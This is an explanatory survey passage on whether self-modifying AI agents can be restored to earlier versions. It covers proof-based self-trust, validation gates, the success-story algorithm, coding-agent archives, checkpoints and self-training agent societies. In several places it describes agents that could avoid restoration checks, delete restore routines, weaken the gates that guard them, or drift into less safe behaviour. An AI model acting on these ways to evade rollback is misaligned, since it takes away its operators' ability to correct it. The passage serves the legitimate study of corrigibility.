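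If both agents use the same theory, this axiom makes the theory inconsistent. Applied to 0 = 1, the axiom means that if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. This amounts to stating that the theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. More specifically, by Löb's theorem, if a theory proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it already proves the statement. The agent could then prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

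Without the axiom, the argument fails, so an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't use it to approve a successor with the same design and theory. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle and argue that it also affects the Gödel machine.

Too much trust in later versions of itself leads an agent into the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or leave itself unchanged and choose again at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. The button gets pressed either way, so it concludes that waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because the obstacle prevents it from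 justifying waiting, so it presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that uses a series of theories. T0 is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. (These numbered theories are unrelated to the target set T.) An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6, which can approve one that reasons in T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't approve another in this way.

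A more promising solution uses an infinite series of theories so the agent can keep rewriting itself. Each theory trusts the next, but only for statements of the form "for every number ℓ, some checkable condition holds", such as "the AI does not destroy the world in its first ℓ steps". A comparison of discounted utilities can be written in this form if the environment is computable.

These results concern agents that reason by formal proof, which no practical system does for most of its decisions. But the procrastination paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also arose, in almost the same form, in a system designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs.

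### A promise to revert later

The paper doesn't discuss restoring old code, but two consequences follow from its arguments. The first comes from replacing "press the button" with "restore the old program". An agent might approve an upgrade because a later version will restore the old program if necessary. The later version can then put off restoring it for the same reason. Every version expects a later one to restore the old program, but S is 0.

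A deadline prevents versions from putting off the restoration forever. Suppose the old program must be restored by step 100. Earlier versions may still delay, but the version with the last chance to restore it can't justify waiting if its theory proves only true statements, because no later version could restore the program in time.

The deadline has to be a fixed date, because each new version of the agent could restart the count on a deadline like "within ten steps from now". The agent must also be unable to alter the clock. Even then, a deadline won't help an agent whose theory asserts its own soundness, because such a theory is inconsistent and can also prove that waiting at the last step is fine.

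The deadline also puts the promise in a form that the infinite series of theories covers. In a computable, deterministic environment, anyone can check "the old program is back by step 100" by running the model for 100 steps. There is no such check for "the old program will come back eventually", and the series doesn't cover promises of that form. With the finite series, an agent that starts in T7 can hand the decision on only seven times.

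### Why a successor cannot vouch for its predecessor

The second consequence is that approval works in only one direction. An agent that reasons in T7 can approve a successor that reasons in T6. To approve restoring its predecessor, the successor would need, by the same argument, to trust everything T7 proves. But T7 contains all of T6, so the successor would have to trust its own theory, which Löb's theorem rules out.

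The infinite series has the same limitation. Each theory proves that the next is consistent. If the next theory could also prove that the earlier one's theorems are true, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. An agent can therefore rewrite itself indefinitely, but it can never use this argument to approve the exact program it replaced.

This doesn't make the old program unrecoverable. There are several ways round the problem:

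- The successor may be able to prove directly that the old program performs well, without trusting its proofs. This would be easy for the mower's commuter program, which contains no proofs.
- It can install a copy of the old program that reasons in T5 instead of T7. This would fail a test for identical code, though it might pass one for equal performance. Upgrading and undoing the upgrade would then use up two of the seven rewrites.
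- The designer can make restoration the successor's fallback, since the verifier demands a proof only for departures from the fallback. The original agent would first have to prove that a successor with this fallback was good enough, allowing for the delay and the chance of losing the backup.
- An operator can reload the old file without proving anything in T6.

The obstacle therefore lowers S for agents that require this kind of proof, but it doesn't change F. O stays high if the operator has a copy and can reach the machine.

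### Limits on the models an agent can reach

A designer might ask whether the agent will still be able to learn after many rewrites, instead of proving that each rewrite is good. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition for preserving that ability. The paper first circulated as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, a title that refers to the conflict between immediate gains and later learning.

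They consider an agent that learns to classify examples, and call the set of all classification rules it could reach through its own edits the policy-reachable envelope. They measure the set's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, if the agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1, so an agent that keeps raising the degree to fit its latest data can increase the capacity without limit.

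Wang and colleagues prove that the family of rules is learnable if and only if its capacity has a finite limit. Learnable means that some fixed number of examples is enough, with high probability, to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever the distribution of the data. Limiting each version's capacity separately isn't enough. If every version contains a single rule, each has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that could reach such a version for every possible labelling would have unlimited capacity.

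Under one proposal, the agent accepts an edit only if it reduces the error on a separate validation set by a set margin and the new rules stay within a family of limited capacity, fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ. If the initial error is 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten edits.

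The gates protect learning, but they also stop the agent from returning to an earlier version, which the paper doesn't mention. An accepted edit has a lower validation error than the version it replaced, so if the agent later proposes the old version with the same validation set, the proposal fails the first gate. For example, an edit that slightly improves classification and deletes the restore routine can pass both gates, but its reversal would fail the first. An agent that strictly follows this rule has an S of 0 for identical code, so a designer who wants rollback has to provide a way for someone to bypass the gates.

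The guarantee also holds only if the agent can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that another gate added to protect them would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved the problem. Their proofs assume independent examples from a fixed distribution, which an agent that changes its own surroundings is unlikely to have. They also accept that large neural networks often learn much better than such worst-case theory predicts, so an agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still be able to learn.

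*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument, but it has the same three authors, so it isn't an independent test of their theory. It describes a point of no return, after which further feedback may not make the agent correctable again. In a small synthetic experiment, the authors compared a learner that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued. The two had almost the same accuracy, 0.917 and 0.915. When both received the same correction, the first improved by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. The reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times larger than the difference between those improvements, so this is weak evidence even for the toy problem.

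Their point of no return concerns teaching, so an operator with a saved copy could still restore a learner that had passed it. But they propose a useful pre-deployment test that gives the edited learner a fixed batch of corrections and measures how much its behaviour changes. An operator could run this test on a copy before approving an edit to see whether the edited learner still responds to correction, though a learner that passed might never restore the old program by itself.

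## Undoing changes to code and weights in systems that have been built

Researchers who build self-modifying systems usually restore earlier versions themselves or have a fixed program outside the part that changes do it, rather than relying on the modified system. Their systems differ more in what they save, from a few overwritten numbers to a full copy of every working version.

### A stack of old policies

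*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) tests an early working design, the success-story algorithm, on mazes and arithmetic. The learner has one continuous life, and its clock keeps running from one task to the next. Its policy is a set of probabilities that some of its own actions can change. Before such an action runs, the learner copies the probabilities it is about to overwrite onto a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. From time to time it also adds a tag recording the current time t and the total reward so far, R(t).

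At each check, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. If the stack has no tags, add one for the present moment and stop.
2. Otherwise, calculate the average reward per time step since the newest tag. Calculate it also since the tag before that, or since the start of the learner's life if there is no earlier tag.
3. If the first average is higher, keep all the changes, add a new tag and stop.
4. If it isn't, use the saved copies to undo every change since the newest tag, delete that tag and go back to step 1.

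In the following invented example, the learner makes change A just after step 100 and change B just after step 200.

| Time | Total reward | Newest tag | Rate since newest tag | Rate since the one before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | None | | | Add a tag |
| 200 | 60 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Keep A, add a tag |
| 300 | 90 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Undo B |
| 300 | 90 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Keep A, add a tag |

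The algorithm evaluates a change by all the reward that follows it, because an early change may make later ones possible. A good change can therefore be undone because of a later bad one. If the learner had earned nothing between steps 200 and 300, the total would have stayed at 60. The algorithm would have undone B, and then A as well, because the reward rate since step 100 would have been 0.20, no higher than the lifetime average. It would have undone A even though A had doubled the reward rate before B reduced it to zero.

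The algorithm learns from a single run, so it can't distinguish a bad change from bad luck. If the tasks become harder at step 200, it attributes the drop in reward to B. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense in a world where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. By the same reasoning, a harmful change can stay in place if the tasks happen to become easier after it is made.

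The success-story algorithm worked well in experiments. In one, the learner searched for programs that would steer it to as many as seven goals in a maze, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had used. When it simply carried these probabilities over to each new set of goals, it needed about 1.82 million steps and finished with 996 changes still in effect, compared with about 873,000 steps and 63 changes when it used the success-story algorithm. Part of the gain came from undoing changes that had fitted the policy too closely to the fifth goal, which made a program for the sixth easier to find.

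In another experiment, the learner could combine simple instructions into its own learning routines. The tasks progressed from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸, which it learned to calculate almost perfectly. It made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 remained at the end.

The stack can restore the learner's earlier policy, and so its earlier code, but not the world, the clock or the learner's working memory. It undoes changes only in reverse order, so the learner can't undo an earlier change and keep a later one. The algorithm also doesn't save the changes it removes, so the learner would have to rediscover the later change to get it back.

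### When the learner affects the timing

In the arithmetic experiment, the learner had some influence over when checks happened. A special instruction ended each run of self-modifications, and the next check came after a set number of non-zero rewards. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that a learner can use such an instruction to protect itself from restoration for a while. They limited this by fixing the number of rewards at five.

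Checking after a fixed number of rewards still leaves a gap. A wrong answer in these tasks earned nothing, so a change that stopped the learner from finding right answers would also have stopped the checks. The safeguard was a lower limit of 0.001 on every probability, so no instruction was ever ruled out completely. But the task x + y takes one instruction with three parameters. If all four values were at the lower limit, the learner would have only a 1 in 10¹² chance of writing that instruction on a given attempt. The old policy could return eventually, but perhaps not soon enough to be useful. Triggering checks by elapsed time as well as by rewards would close the gap.

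The whisky-and-gold test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has no mechanism for undoing the change to the agent. Once the whisky has raised the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, the agent has no action that lowers it again. The agent may still remember the route to the gold, but if it draws its random moves evenly from four directions, it makes the move it intends only 32.5 per cent of the time. An operator could restore the original rate at once, because it is a single number.

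### An archive of working versions

A system can also leave the old agent alone and write the new one somewhere else. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did this with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The system borrows the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but it tests each rewrite on coding tasks instead of demanding a proof. Each round has three steps:

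1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every archived agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

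The language model's weights never change, and the agents can't alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. In an 80-round run, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version that had no archive and always continued from the latest agent that could still edit code. It did worse, because one poor change made the next improvement harder.

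The archive also let the system keep building on changes that lowered scores at first. Two ancestors of the best agent, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier version. The success-story algorithm might have undone either change if it had run a check while scores were still low.

In this system, an old agent returns when the selection rule picks it as a parent again. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of being picked in each round has about a 55 per cent chance of returning within 80 rounds. But its return only starts a new branch, and its other descendants stay in the archive. Somebody has to intervene to replace a newer agent with an old one. Zhang and colleagues say that the archive makes such a rollback possible, and their agents ran in sandboxes that prevented them from modifying the host machine. A successor's goals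 therefore have little effect on whether an operator can restore its predecessor.

The archive contains the agents' code but not the language model, which Zhang and colleagues reached through its provider. They later ran the same two agents with other models:

| Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), as in the original run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
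| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Restoring an agent's old behaviour requires the old model as well as the old code, because the model acts as an interpreter for the code. If the provider had replaced the original model with o3-mini, the best agent's score would, on these figures, fall from 50 to 33 per cent even if an operator restored its code exactly.

Later systems extend the design in ways that affect recovery. *Hyperagents* (2026) also keeps an archive, but its agents can rewrite the procedure that generates improvements, which was handwritten and fixed in the original. Restoring only the code for solving tasks would leave the altered improvement procedure in place. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, so an old version's chance of being a parent again depends on how well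 they perform.

The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which changes itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it is running. Restarting the agent from its original file removes the patches, unless the agent has also saved them over that file. In that case, an operator needs a separate copy of the original to undo them.

### Testing a change before adopting it

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents whose language model is frozen but whose harness can change. The harness is everything around the model, such as its prompts, tools and code. The agent proposes a modification, and a validation rule compares the modified agent with the current one on a sample of tasks. If the modified agent fails this comparison, the current one stays in use, so there is nothing to undo.

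Let J be an agent's expected reward on a user's task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Z be the current agent's failure rate. The modification's gain has a lower limit:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Here L is the gain on tasks the current agent fails, averaged over all tasks, and δ is a limit on how much rewards change on average on tasks it gets right. If Z is 0.4 and δ is 0.05, the second term is 0.03, so any L above 0.03 guarantees an improvement. The rule needs a wider margin because it relies on estimates. If the estimates of L and Z could each be off by 0.02 and the estimate of the change by 0.03, the measured gain would have to exceed 0.02 + 0.62 × 0.08, or about 0.07.

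This guarantee covers only average performance. With δ at 0.05, a modified agent could fail on every task from one group of users if that group accounted for 5 per cent of the tasks its predecessor handled well. If the operator had defined return as equal average performance, the operator would have no sign of this loss.

The rule can also be very cautious. Cai and colleagues tried a rule of this kind on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, where a language model produced 288 modifications. Repeated tests suggested that 95 of them met the target for improvement, but the rule accepted only two. One rejected modification raised the number of successes from 56 to 89 in 168 runs. The rule's decision was based on only 48 tasks, too few to be confident of the gain. The experiment covered single updates, so it didn't test the theory's prediction that gains would accumulate over a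 long chain.

Like the validation gates of Wang, Dorchen and Jin, the rule makes it hard to return to an old harness unless changes in the users' tasks make that harness better again.

Operators therefore need another way to undo changes. Cai and colleagues mention MOSS, a system that asks the user to approve each update and rolls back if the updated agent fails a health check. Like the watchdog in the upgrade example, a health check responds to breakdowns, so MOSS won't roll back an update that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing unless the check tests for that.

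Cai and colleagues also prove that an update that improves an agent can leave it unable to improve further. Their example has four equally common tasks, and the agent at first solves only one. Its first update lets it solve a second, which raises its expected reward from 0.25 to 0.5. After that, none of the modifications it proposes has any effect. Another agent has the same starting point and first update but goes on to solve a third task. No test before the first update could distinguish the two agents.

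Restoring the old harness wouldn't help the stuck agent in the example, because the old version always proposes the same first update and would soon get stuck again. An operator would also have to change something else, such as how the agent generates proposals.

### Reloading weights and training them back

The simplest way to make weight changes reversible is to save a checkpoint, a file that records all the weights at one moment. Reloading it restores the weights exactly. If training will continue, the file must also include the optimiser state, such as the momentum.

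The reversible training method of Maclaurin and colleagues also restores weights exactly. It stores 0.15 bits per weight at each step, or about 150 megabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, while a full copy of the weights takes 32 gigabytes. The method saves a lot of space for someone who might need any of the last hundred versions.

If nobody saved anything, the remaining option is to train the model on examples of its old behaviour. This may restore the behaviour the examples cover, but it seldom restores the original weights.

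A hypothetical mower shows the difference. It adds up a weight for each signal it detects and drives home if the total is positive. At first, the weight is 1 for "battery low" and 0 for "dark". Bad training on daytime examples then lowers the battery weight to −1. To repair this, the owner trains the mower on evening examples, in which both signals are present, until the total is 1 again. Each example raises both weights equally, so the battery weight ends at 0 and the darkness weight at 1.

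On a dark evening with a low battery, the mower now behaves as it did originally. But in daylight it ignores a low battery, and after dark it drives home even when fully charged. The owner wouldn't find either fault by testing it on more dark evenings with a low battery. Restoring the mower from a checkpoint would have avoided both faults.

Research on language models suggests that further training can undo the effects of earlier training, whether those effects were good or bad. *Language Models Resist Alignment* reports that models trained to behave well tend to drift back toward their pretraining behaviour when trained further. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they could reverse this with relatively few good examples.

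These findings are compatible if a short period of training leaves most of the earlier behaviour recoverable from the weights. A small set of examples can't describe everything a model used to do, so most of the information needed for a broad recovery must have survived in the model. But good results on a safety test show only that the model has returned to the set of states that pass that test. It may still differ from the original in ways the test doesn't measure.

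### A claim of irreversible loss

In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues argued in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself, remain isolated and stay safe all at once. They concluded that isolated self-training makes the agents irreversibly less safe.

The model represents safety as an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible output the probability it should have by human standards. In each round, the agents produce N outputs and train only on those. The society of agents is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state and chance, with no new information about π*.

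Wang and colleagues derive from this that the information the agents hold about π* can never increase. This follows from the same principle as the rule that processing can't create information. But the result allows the amount to stay the same, so isolation alone doesn't imply a loss.

The rest of the argument concerns rare outputs. If a type of safe answer makes up one output in 1,000 and the agents train on 1,000 outputs, the training data have a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Wang and colleagues assume that an answer's probability then tends to shrink unless the data contain something similar. Their theorem applies once part of the safe range has become this rare.

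The simplest case supports part of this argument. Suppose that the agents filter nothing and exactly copy the frequencies in their training data. Once a kind of answer has disappeared from the data, the agents will never produce it again, so its absence is an absorbing state. But unsafe answers disappear in the same way. If 1 per cent of the outputs are unsafe at the start, the expected share remains 1 per cent in every later round, even as the outputs become less varied.

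The paper's measure of safety doesn't separate these outcomes. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π* ‖ P) = Σ_z π*(z) log(π*(z)/P(z))

where P(z) is the probability that the agents produce output z. The divergence becomes infinite as soon as the agents lose a single answer that the ideal distribution would sometimes give, even if all their remaining answers are safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second route, in which the outputs stay safe but become narrower, and count it as a decline in safety.

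Their experiment gives more direct evidence of harm. They ran two self-training systems based on Qwen3-8B, a language model, for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning to update the weights, and the other collected lessons in a memory. Both became easier to trick into answering harmful requests and did worse on a test of truthfulness. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale.

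This shows that such systems can become less safe, but both systems were isolated, so the comparison can't show that isolation was the cause. Neither system closely matches the theory, which assumes that agents update their weights by imitating sampled outputs. The paper also treats Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a closed system, although one of its example conversations begins with a post that it attributes to a user.

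Even if the decline is real, it is "irreversible" only in a limited sense. The isolation condition rules out corrections from outside, so the theorem can't apply to a society whose operator reloads an old checkpoint. In the terms of the upgrade example, the claim is about S, the successor's own chance of return, not O, the chance of return with an outside party. Wang and colleagues propose rolling back to the last checkpoint verified as safe when the agents drift too far, but they don't test this.

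The claim doesn't settle S either. If the agents keep a copy of their original weights on their own disk, the augmented state includes that copy and all its information about π*, however much the working weights drift. A fixed program inside the society could reload the copy every 20 rounds without using any outside information, so the society would still be isolated. The paper's model excludes such a backup because its training rule uses only the latest outputs.

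Reloading also discards whatever the agents have learned since the copy was made. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial reset that keeps knowledge judged safe and useful. An isolated society can measure how far its weights have moved from the originals, but it can't determine from that distance which changes to keep.
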